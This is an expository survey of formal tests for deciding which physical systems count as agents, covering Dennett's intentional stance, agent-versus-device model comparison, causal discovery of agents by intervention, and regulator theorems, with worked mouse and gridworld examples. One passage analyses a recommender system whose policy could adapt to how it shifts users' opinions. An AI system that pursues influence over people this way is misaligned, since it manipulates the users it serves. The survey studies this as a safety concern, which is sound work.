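# Formal tests of agency and where they disagree about which physical systems are agents

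## What a test of agency has to decide

An agent is, roughly, something that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. A test of agency is a formal rule that takes a description of a physical system and classifies the system as an agent or not, or assigns it a degree of agency. People easily judge that a mouse is an agent and a rock is not, but they disagree about thermostats. Researchers in artificial intelligence, artificial life, biology and physics have written explicit rules for making these judgments, and the rules do not all give the same results.

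One practical use for a test of agency is in value learning, where an AI infers what people value from evidence about them. The AI has a world model, an internal representation of what exists and how it behaves. A good model contains cells, organs, bodies, firms, vending machines and other AIs, but a list of their particles doesn't show which of them have the preferences the AI is meant to learn. The AI has to find the humans in its model before it can work out what they want, and a test of agency is one proposed way to narrow the search, though passing the test would not by itself show that a thing's preferences matter. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, want a test that helps identify AI systems that pursue goals, because a system that does so competently can be dangerous, and engineers can assemble one from parts that don't pursue any goal themselves.

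Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, illustrates the problem of finding agents with cellular automata. These are toy worlds made of cells that each hold one of a few states, with a fixed rule that computes the next state of the whole world from the present one. Oesterheld prints a snapshot of one and remarks that it is very unclear which patterns of cell states are agents and what they prefer. This problem doesn't arise in game theory, because its models list the players and their goals from the start. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that traditional models of rational action also take the agent as given and place it outside its environment, even though real agents are made of the same stuff they act on.

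Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, find no agreed definition of agency in the literature. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have mostly taken human intentional action as their model case, which makes it hard to describe simpler kinds of agency in positive terms.

### The working vocabulary

The part of the world under test is the system, and everything else is its environment. For a thermostat, the system might be the sensor and the switch, and the environment the boiler, the room and the weather. The system could just as well include the boiler.

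A small example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) illustrates most of the other ideas. A mouse stands at the centre of a grid. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse observes which before moving one way or the other. A policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, by which a system's outputs depend on what it has observed. Suppose this mouse's policy is to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. A utility function represents a goal by giving a number to each outcome. If getting the cheese counts +1 and missing it −1, the policy has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A mouse that never missed would average 1, and one that moved at random would average 0.

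Bayes' rule gives the way to revise the probability of a hypothesis $h$ when data come in:

$$P(h \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(\text{data})}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data, and $P(\text{data} \mid h)$ is the likelihood, the probability of seeing those data if the hypothesis is true. Suppose an observer gives even odds to two hypotheses: the mouse seeks cheese and succeeds 80% of the time, or it moves at random. The mouse then goes to the cheese five times in a row. The likelihood of this is about 0.33 under the first hypothesis and 0.03 under the second, so the probability of cheese-seeking rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. If the observer had started with a probability of 0.01, the same five moves would have raised it to only about 0.10. Oesterheld applies the rule with utility functions as the hypotheses. The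 likelihood then guards against ascribing goals too easily. For example, physical disorder increases almost everywhere, whether or not a particular structure is present, so its increase is poor evidence that the structure has that increase as a goal.

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows for direct causal influence. In the example, arrows run from the cheese's position to the mouse's move, and from both of these to whether the mouse gets the cheese. An intervention differs from an observation because it sets a variable from outside and disconnects it from its usual causes. Someone who sees the mouse go left should raise the probability that the cheese is on the left from 0.5 to 0.8, but someone who carries the mouse left learns nothing about the cheese and should keep the probability at 0.5. Moving the cheese, however, does change which way the mouse tends to go.

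Entropy measures uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits, which makes a fair coin toss worth exactly one bit. The cheese's position has an entropy of one bit. So does the mouse's move, for an observer who cannot see the cheese. For an observer who can, only 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the move remain. The difference, 0.28 bits, is the mutual information between position and move, the amount that knowledge of one provides about the other. It would be a full bit for a mouse that always found the cheese, and also a full bit for a mouse that always ran away from it, since mutual information takes no account of which outcome is the better one. (Papers that use natural logarithms report the same quantities in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

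### Dennett's stances

Several of the tests try to formalize an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagines trying to predict a computer opponent's next move in chess. From the physical stance, the player would use the laws of nature to trace the effects of the machine's physical state through its circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player would follow the program, assuming the machine runs as designed. From the intentional stance, the player would ignore both the circuits and the program and predict the best move for something that wants to win and knows what the machine knows about the position.

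*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out the steps of the intentional stance. An observer first treats the thing as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer then predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. Anyone can do this for a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, without knowing anything about the mouse's nerves or training.

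The intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, is also easy to misuse. Dennett's example is a lectern credited with believing that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already, and the belief and desire were chosen to fit. For people, animals and chess computers, the stance yields predictions that are hard to get any other way. Dennett's only criterion for a true believer is that this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and voluminously.

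*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) formalizes this by leaving out the design stance and comparing two kinds of description. An agent description specifies a function that the system optimizes, while a device description gives a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, without mentioning goals. The rule can be as simple as "turn right at a wall". Because it need not involve any physics, a device description is much less demanding than Dennett's physical stance.

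### Families of tests

The formal proposals fall into roughly seven families, which overlap in places.

- Model-comparison tests, such as that of Orseau and colleagues, weigh how well an agent description and a device description account for the same record of behaviour.
- Causal-discovery tests use interventions to find systems that, in the definition of Kenton and colleagues, would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.
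- Measures of goal-directedness score how well the hypothesis that a system pursues some goal predicts its behaviour; the one MacDermott and colleagues propose, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, takes a uniformly random guess as its baseline.
- Measures of optimization count how small a share of the possible outcomes is as good as the one the system reached.
- Markov-blanket approaches look for a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside independent of what is outside.
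- Self-maintenance accounts, of which *A Matter of Time* (2026) is a recent one, ground agency in physical organization that regenerates itself as it decays.
- Information measures work from the statistical dependence between variables, as when Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016), in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, propose integrated patterns in space and time as the building block for a definition of agents.

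### Four ways in which the tests differ

A test of agency may use behaviour, the results of interventions, internal states or physical organization as evidence. Kenton and colleagues show why the choice matters with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. A record of the rock's behaviour would show it ideally placed to stop the flow. But the rock would not adapt if someone widened the pipe, and only a test that uses interventions, actual or imagined, can detect this.

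Other researchers want evidence about a system's internal processes. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour becomes the marker of agency by default, even though very different internal processes can produce the same performance. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) take a machine's internal dynamics together with a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. They check whether the machine's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about the hidden part and whether its outputs are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. They do not check whether treating the machine as an agent helps predict its behaviour, which is central to Dennett's proposal. Evidence about physical organization differs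 from evidence about computation, because two machines could run the same computation while only one of them replaced its own worn parts.

The available evidence depends on the case. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, a proposal for finding agents in raw data, acknowledges that nobody can look inside humans as its method would require, though an AI's internals may be open to inspection. For past events, there may be only a record of behaviour.

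A test of agency can give a yes-or-no result, a degree, or both. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues gives only a yes-or-no result. Barzegar and colleagues use both. On their account, an agent models its environment, which a thing without parts cannot do, and above that threshold, the more complex an agent's models are, the more complex the agent is.

Different tests measure degrees of agency on different scales. Orseau and colleagues compute a probability, where 0.5 means that the agent and device descriptions account for the behaviour equally well, not that the system is half an agent. MEG can exceed 1, and its maximum rises with the number of decisions and the number of options in each, because a larger problem leaves more room for evidence of a goal. An AI that used these numbers to decide whose preferences to learn would need a cut-off or a set of weights, which someone would have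 to choose.

A test of agency can take the boundary between system and environment as given, or it can determine the boundary itself. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of small simulated agents, likewise takes a predefined set of network nodes as the agent, but acknowledges that a more fundamental account would have to determine which subset of a larger network is the agent. That would be hard, because even a patch of a hundred cells in a cellular automaton has $2^{100}$ subsets, or about $10^{30}$.

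*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* attempts the search statistically. It groups variables that share a lot of mutual information, then checks whether each group's inputs and outputs account for nearly all the dependence between its inside and its outside. Kenton and colleagues take an intermediate approach, in which the researcher supplies the variables and the algorithm identifies which of them are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. Oesterheld avoids the choice by considering every finite set of cells, and expects that meaningless sets will receive only utility functions that are indifferent between all outcomes.

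Finally, a test's verdict may be about the system alone or about the system relative to an observer. Dennett wrote in 1971 that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. By 1981 he was discouraging the more radical reading of this claim, arguing that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Orseau and colleagues describe their result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

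*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) holds that every measurement of agency is relative to a frame, meaning the choices someone must make before a test can run, such as the boundary, the variables and what counts as a goal. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) instead treats dependence on the observer as a defect of modelling agents from outside, and looks for an account of agency within the system. Even if agency is relative to a frame, two observers who fix the same boundary, variables, candidate goals and priors, and use the same data, will compute the same answer.

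### Agreement on typical cases

Two tests of agency can agree on all the typical cases and still disagree about others. Humans change their behaviour when they learn that their actions have new effects, they repair their own bodies, and what they do next is better predicted from their goals than from any usable physics. A rock has none of these features. Tests based on different properties will therefore separate humans from rocks in the same way, but they will disagree about systems that have only some of the properties. Kenton and colleagues name two such borderline cases, thermostats and the policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward.

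The word "agent" is already applied to very different systems. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that the biologist Michael Levin has argued that even memories can count as agents, that some definitions equate agency with self-maintenance, and that some approaches in AI extend the term to systems as simple as thermostats. The paper reserves the word for systems that decide on the basis of utilities. Barzegar and colleagues place their account between the physicist Carlo Rovelli's, on which every interacting system is an agent, and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's, which requires some minimal degree of consciousness. They also accept that ants are agents and that, at another scale, so is the anthill. All these usages count humans as agents but differ over cases such as memories, thermostats and anthills, so checking them against humans cannot settle which to use.

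## Comparing an agent description with a device description

Orseau and colleagues stay close to Dennett's idea that a system counts as an agent if treating it as one predicts its behavior well. In their test, an observer records what a system receives and what it does, then works out whether an agent description or a device description makes the record more probable. The system's inner workings don't matter. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can pick strong moves without searching ahead, so it merely reacts to the board. But a description of its mechanism is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. A device description works better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws give its path directly, while saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows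 a parabola.

### The two mixtures

At each step $t$ the system receives an input $x_t$ and returns an output $y_t$. A device $d$ is any rule that assigns probabilities to the next output on the basis of the history so far. The observer doesn't know which device the system might be, and therefore averages over a whole set of them, giving each a prior weight $w_d$ (the weights add up to 1):

$$M_d(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})=\sum_{d} w_d\, d(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})$$

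This is the likelihood of the whole record of $T$ steps if the system is some device or other.

For agents, the observer needs a list of candidate utility functions and a model of the environment. Together these determine, for each utility function $u$ and each step, the set $Y^*_t$ of actions with the highest expected future utility. A perfectly rational agent would always choose from this set, so a single slip would rule it out. Orseau and colleagues allow for slips with an epsilon-greedy policy, which takes one of the best actions with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. If $Y$ is the set of all actions,

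$$\pi_{u,\varepsilon}(y_t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{|Y^*_t|} & \text{if } y_t\in Y^*_t\\[2ex] \dfrac{\varepsilon}{|Y|-|Y^*_t|} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They average the resulting likelihoods over every value of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, and then over the goals, with a weight $w_u$ for each. This gives $M_g$, the likelihood of the record if the system is some agent or other. With even prior odds between the two hypotheses, Bayes' rule yields

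$$P(\text{agent}\mid \text{record})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

The observer supplies all the priors, and the even odds only set the starting point. The weights $w_d$ spread the device hypothesis over many rules, so a record that fits just one of them gets a low likelihood. A device's weight could, for example, halve for every extra bit in its program. The weights $w_u$ spread the agent hypothesis over many goals in the same way. The flat prior on $\varepsilon$ lets the observer learn how reliable an agent is. For a given goal, if an agent has taken the best action in all of its first ten steps, the probability that it does so in the eleventh is 11/12.

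### The gridworld trials

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device hypothesis covers rules that depend only on the triangle's last move and on what lies in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of the four colours). This gives 24 contexts and more than $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The observer learns each context separately, starting with a probability of 1/4 for each move. If the triangle has made the same move all $n$ times in a context, the observer gives that move a probability of $(n+1)/(n+4)$ the next time. The agent hypothesis covers four goals, one per balloon, each with a weight of 1/4, and assumes that the agent knows the full map.

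The scores are negative log likelihoods in nats, so a lower score means better prediction. A gap of 2.3 nats means the record is ten times as probable under one description as under the other.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |
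| Change of goal on the way, agent allowed to switch | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| The same path, agent not allowed to switch | 64.5 | 92.1 |

Guessing blindly among four moves gives a log loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, per step, which adds up to 34.7 nats over 25 steps. For the circling path, the device description's loss is about half that. The agent description does worse than guessing, because heading for any of the balloons wouldn't explain a circular path. The odds against the path coming from an agent are hundreds of millions to one.

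The odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1 on the straight run to a balloon and nearly 100,000 to 1 on the clumsy 66-step route. On the clumsy route, the agent description beats guessing by about 19 nats, while the device description beats it by only 8. The odds are higher there because a modest advantage per step adds up over a longer record. The posterior therefore measures how much evidence there is for a goal, not how well the system pursues it.

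Guessing gives a log loss of 138.6 nats on the random path, and neither description predicts the path any better. The posterior probability of "device" is still 0.92. The test has only two hypotheses, so it has to classify noise as either an agent or a device.

Allowing the goal to change matters most for humans, who often switch goals halfway. In this trial the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. An agent with one fixed goal would hardly ever take such a path, so the test favours the device description by odds of about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then use a prior that lets the agent change its goal at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. On a path of a hundred steps with no change of goal, this prior lowers the log-probability of the path under the agent description by less than five nats. Here it raises it by 62 nats, and for the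 same path the test now favours the agent description by odds of several hundred trillion to one. The comparison is a little uneven, because the device is not allowed to change its rule midway.

Other priors have smaller effects. An observer who starts with a probability of only 0.01 for "agent" would still reach about 0.9 on the straight run. The number of candidate goals matters more. With four goals, the agent description's log-likelihood is ln 4 nats lower than it would be if the observer knew which balloon the triangle was after. With about four thousand equally weighted goals, only one of which fitted the path, the agent and device descriptions would tie on the same run. The result also depends on the choice of devices, because the rules in these trials respond only to the next cell. A device that could sense the direction of a balloon might have predicted the straight run just as well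 as the agent description did.

Since the experimenter steered the triangle, the test had no true answer to find. The trials show that the verdicts match how the paths look, and Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing the verdicts with human judgements as a next step. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds, and it tests a related method in more complex environments.

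### Too few behaviours to compress

Kenton and colleagues object that the comparison fails in simple settings. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour already has a very short description, and knowing its goal can't make that description shorter.

The formulas bear this out. Suppose that a system can go left or right and has nothing to observe. The device mixture gives "left" a probability of 1/2. An agent that wants to go left does so with probability $1-\varepsilon$, which averages 1/2 when $\varepsilon$ ranges evenly from 0 to 1. An agent that wants to go right goes left with probability $\varepsilon$, which also averages 1/2. Whatever the goals and their weights, $M_g = M_d = 1/2$, and

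$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{left})=\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/2}=\frac12$$

Repeating the choice doesn't help distinguish the two descriptions, and the posterior is still exactly 0.5 after a thousand moves. After $k$ lefts in $n$ moves, the device mixture gives another left a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. The agent mixture gives the same probability for either goal, because a system that has the goal of going right but keeps going left is treated as an agent with a high $\varepsilon$.

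A defender of the test can reply that 0.5 is the correct answer when there is no evidence, and that the example lacks variety in the circumstances. Suppose the mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, getting the cheese is the only candidate goal, and the mouse goes to the cheese in all ten trials, five on each side. The agent mixture gives this record a probability of 1/11. The device mixture gives it $1/6 \times 1/6 = 1/36$, because it has to learn a separate habit for each side. The posterior for the agent description rises to 0.77, and after a hundred faultless trials to 0.96. For a mouse that succeeds in 40 out of 50 trials on each side, it reaches about 0.84. A choice between two actions is therefore enough for the test to favour the agent description, provided that the best action varies and the goal links what the system does in one situation to what it does in another.

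This reply depends on how the observer records the moves. An observer who wrote down "towards the cheese" and "away from it" would need only one habit to describe the mouse, and the posterior would go back to 0.5. The reply also doesn't help with a decision that someone makes only once. Kenton and colleagues can handle such a case because even a simple policy may adapt when circumstances change, but they need evidence about what the system would have done if circumstances had been different.

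### The rock that fits the pipe

Kenton and colleagues also object that the test depends only on what a system actually does, so it may classify things that are optimal by accident, such as the rock that blocks a pipe, as agents.

Whether the rock passes depends on the set-up. If it can only lie there, it has one possible output, both descriptions predict it with certainty, and the posterior is 0.5. The objection has force if the observer treats the rock's size as its output. Suppose there are 100 possible sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, and four equally weighted goals. One goal is to stop the flow, and each of the others requires a different size. The device mixture gives the blocking size a probability of 0.01. The agent mixture gives it about 0.13, since a quarter of the weight is on stopping the flow and half of that quarter falls on the best action. The posterior is then 0.93,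 and the rock counts as an agent.

A defender can answer that stopping the flow should not have been one of only four goals. If the observer had listed a goal for every size, with equal weights, the agent mixture would also have given the perfect fit a probability of 0.01, and the posterior would have been 0.5. On this reply, the observer made the same mistake as in Dennett's lectern example, choosing a desire to suit what the thing already does. The reply is fair, but it means that the verdict depends on the quality of a list of goals drawn up before anyone looks at the rock.

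More data would also help. If someone put the rock in pipes of several widths, the description "stays the same size" would predict every result, while "tries to stop the flow" would fail to. But this amounts to the experiment that Kenton and colleagues recommend.

### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

An observer can also get more evidence by looking inside the system. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) start from a machine with internal states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule (possibly random) that gives the next state. They ask when an observer can consistently read the states as beliefs about something outside the machine.

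Such a reading has two parts. An interpretation map $\psi$ assigns to each machine state $m$ a probability distribution over a hidden variable $h$, which serves as the machine's belief. A model $\kappa$ gives the probability that hidden state $h$ turns into $h'$ and produces the input $s$. The reading is consistent if, whenever input $s$ takes the machine from $m$ to $m'$, the new belief is the one that Bayes' rule requires:

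$$\psi(h'\mid m')=\frac{\sum_h \kappa(h',s\mid h)\,\psi(h\mid m)}{\sum_{h,h''}\kappa(h'',s\mid h)\,\psi(h\mid m)}$$

(The condition applies only to inputs that the model treats as possible.)

Virgo and colleagues give the example of a machine that counts heads and tails. An observer can interpret it as estimating a coin's bias. If it starts with all biases equally probable, then after seven heads and three tails it assigns a probability of 8/12 to heads on the next toss. An observer can also interpret the machine as identifying which of two coins is being tossed, one that lands heads two times in three or one that lands heads one time in three. If the two coins start out equally probable, each head in excess of the tails doubles the odds of the first coin, so seven heads and three tails give odds of 16 to 1. Nothing in the machine's dynamics favours either interpretation, and Virgo and colleagues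 leave open whether wider facts, such as a designer's intention, could settle the choice.

The attributed beliefs may also be false. If someone feeds the counter a strict alternation of heads and tails, its states still update as beliefs about independent tosses should. The interpretation remains consistent because consistency depends only on the machine, not on its surroundings.

Biehl and Virgo extend the method to goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem with a hidden state, in which the goal is to collect reward. Their definition requires Bayesian updating and also requires the machine's output in state $m$ to be the best action for the belief $\psi(m)$. They show that such machines exist by constructing one. Its entire state is a number between 0 and 1, and its output changes when the number passes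 0.1188. If an observer interprets the number as the probability that the world is in a particular one of two hidden states, every output is optimal. The machine never receives the rewards, and both the hidden states and the goal exist only in the interpretation.

These definitions require exact Bayesian updating, which excludes anything that only approximates it, as people presumably do. Yet Virgo and colleagues note that every machine has a trivial consistent interpretation, in which the model has nothing to be uncertain about. They also show that a finite machine can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some of its transitions have probability zero. A finite counter with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of jumping from any state to any other would have only trivial interpretations. A yes-or-no test of belief that required a non-trivial interpretation would therefore depend on a difference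 that no one could measure.

### A goal for every system

The triviality goes further when the observer looks only at behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the observer not just a record of what the system did but its whole policy, including what it would do after any sequence of inputs. This seems to answer the complaint that Orseau and colleagues consider only what actually happened. The observer then looks for a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that also sends out a success signal, which the system doesn't receive. A teleo-environment represents both beliefs and a goal. The observer may attribute it to the system if the system's policy maximises the probability that success occurs at least once.

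Every policy can be described as a rational agent's, because at least a trivial description always fits. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) defines an environment called "doom", in which success is impossible. All policies do equally badly there, so all of them are optimal. An observer can therefore describe any system as a rational agent in a hopeless situation.

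A stricter test would require a teleo-environment for which the policy is uniquely optimal, so that an observer who knew the beliefs and the goal could predict exactly what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that the policies with this property are precisely the deterministic ones. To show that every deterministic policy has it, they construct an environment for a given policy. While the system follows that policy, it succeeds with probability 3/4 at every step, but the first deviation turns the environment into doom. The given policy is therefore certain to succeed eventually, while any other policy runs some risk of deviating before its first success and so never succeeding.

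A random policy is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. At least one of them must do at least as well as that average, so the random policy can't be the only optimal one. For instance, a mouse that tosses a coin to choose between left and right can't do better than both a mouse that always goes left and a mouse that always goes right.

This is a bad result for a yes-or-no test. If the criterion is that some beliefs and some goal make the behaviour optimal, everything is an agent. If the criterion is that they make it uniquely optimal, a clockwork toy is an agent, because we can attribute to it the belief that any other movement would make success impossible, while a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 is not. Requiring sensible updating of beliefs over time doesn't help. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal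 for one teleo-environment remains optimal when the teleo-environment is updated on each action and observation by a form of Bayes' rule, so the belief attributed to the toy stays consistent for as long as the toy runs. The update also assumes that success hasn't happened yet, because the system's actions no longer matter if it has.

McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues, who assume that agents and devices are well-defined classes. The challenge is real, but it doesn't refute the posterior, because Orseau and colleagues ask how probable the behaviour is under a weighted set of goals, not whether some goal fits it. In the gridworld, they fix the environment and allow four goals, and none of the balloons makes circling optimal.

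The theorem does show how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose an observer gave half of the weight on goals to those of the form "behave exactly as this device would", which would put a copy of the device mixture inside the agent mixture. $M_g$ could then never fall below half of $M_d$, so the posterior for "agent" could never fall below 1/3, even for the triangle going round in circles. The natural remedy is to give less weight to goals that take longer to describe. A goal of imitating a device has to include a description of the device, so it is no shorter than that description, whereas "win at Go" is far shorter than a description of the network that plays. But this weighting is an assumption about which goals are plausible, and the observer has to supply it.

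McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank attributions, and so leaves out Dennett's point that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, meaning the best a system can do with limited memory or other resources. Their example is an absent-minded driver who must take the second of many identical exits but can't remember having passed any. If the driver continues past each exit with probability $p$, the chance of success is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. Always turning off and always driving on both fail. Among drivers without memory, then, a random policy is uniquely optimal, so "deterministic" and "uniquely specified" no longer match. A limit on resources thus changes which behaviour a goal can single out, though McGregor and colleagues have only begun to explore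 the consequences.

### Doorstops and detectives

Another way to rank interpretations is by how much the attributed beliefs change. The idea comes from work on regulators, systems that keep something within acceptable limits. Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but researchers in artificial life have since built many machines that work without any apparent model. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects interpretation maps to a related principle in control theory, though its result requires the controller to observe everything it controls. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop that requirement and prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having a model of its environment.

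If regulation succeeds, there is a set $R$ of combined states of the regulator and environment that lies within the acceptable limits, and the pair never leaves $R$ once inside. When the regulator is in state $x$, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states $y$ for which $(x,y)$ belongs to $R$. Since the pair stays in $R$, these beliefs remain consistent with whatever the regulator senses.

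The theorem covers even a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one, unchanging belief to it. A detective who examines clues and questions witnesses also fits the theorem, but the beliefs attributed to the detective narrow as evidence comes in. By this standard, the rock in the pipe is like the doorstop. It also has only one state, so any belief attributed to it would stay the same if the pipe became wider. Virgo and colleagues expect many systems to fall between the doorstop and the detective. They suggest that a numerical score could rank some interpretations above others, but they don't yet propose one.

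## Finding agents in a causal graph by intervention

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. To tell the rock in the pipe from something that blocks the pipe on purpose, they would change the effects of blocking the pipe and check whether the system's behaviour changes.

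*Discovering Agents* turns this definition into a procedure. The experimenter supplies the variables and the results of experiments on them, and the procedure returns a diagram of the decisions, the goals they serve and the agents they belong to.

### The mouse on the ice

The worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and the mouse can't see it before moving. The object-level variables are the mouse's choice $D$, its new position $X$, and whether it gets the cheese, $U$. Arrows run from $D$ to $X$ and from $X$ to $U$.

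Each of these has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of $D$ is the mouse's decision rule. The mechanism of $X$ is the probability $p$ of moving as chosen, and the mechanism of $U$ is the probability $q$ that the cheese is on the right. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

With the original numbers this is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, so choosing left succeeds 30% of the time. If $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, choosing left succeeds 70% of the time and choosing right 30%, so a mouse that wants cheese will change its rule from "go right" to "go left".

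| Moves as chosen ($p$) | Cheese on the right ($q$) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |

If someone intervenes on an object-level variable, for example by moving the cheese in a single trial, the mouse has no way of knowing and can't respond. An intervention on a mechanism, such as changing $q$, applies to every trial, so a mouse that learns from earlier trials can adapt. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse into the same world repeatedly and reading off its rule once it has finished learning. They add that an exact reading would take infinitely many trials.

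In most physical systems, changing one mechanism does not change the others. For example, countries differ in altitude, but altitude affects temperature in the same way in all of them. Researchers in causal machine learning often assume that all mechanisms are independent in this way. The mouse violates this assumption because its decision rule depends on the ice and on where the cheese tends to be. The procedure looks for such dependences.

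### From experiments to labels

The procedure first finds the arrows, using what Kenton and colleagues call leave-one-out causal discovery. To check whether one variable directly affects another, the experimenter fixes all the other variables, sets the first to different values, and sees whether the distribution of the second changes. The mouse example has six variables, counting the mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check. The experiments yield two arrows between mechanisms, one from the ice and one from the cheese, both to the mouse's rule. No arrows run the other way, because retraining the mouse to go left would not change the ice or the cheese.

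The mouse doesn't care about its position for its own sake, only as a way to reach the cheese. To capture this, the procedure picks out some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal edges. An arrow from the mechanism of $W$ to the mechanism of $V$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. $V$'s mechanism still responds to $W$'s mechanism after the experimenter has stopped $W$ from affecting anything further down the graph.
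2. $V$'s mechanism no longer responds once the experimenter has stopped $V$ itself from affecting anything.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule meets both conditions. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph, so the first condition requires no cuts. For the second, the experimenter can set $p$ to 0.5, which makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse then has a 0.5 chance of success whatever it does and wherever the cheese tends to be, so it has no reason to adapt. The arrow from the ice fails the first condition. If the experimenter sets $q$ to 0.5, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice.

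The procedure labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. In the mouse example, the mouse's choice is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is an ordinary chance variable. If no edges connect the mechanisms, the procedure finds no agents.

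Kenton and colleagues use the method to re-examine a proposal for safer recommendation systems. The proposal was to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if developers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to content would change the model's predictions, which would change the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that the influence is goal-directed. The original diagram omitted the mechanisms, so it did not show how developers obtained the user model.

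### Five assumptions and a theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. In plain words, these are:

1. Each agent has at least one decision that affects something it values. Its decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of every other agent.
2. Every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes, and given what the other agents do.
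3. Agents choose between equally good rules in a fixed order, so they never switch rules without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges coming in.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

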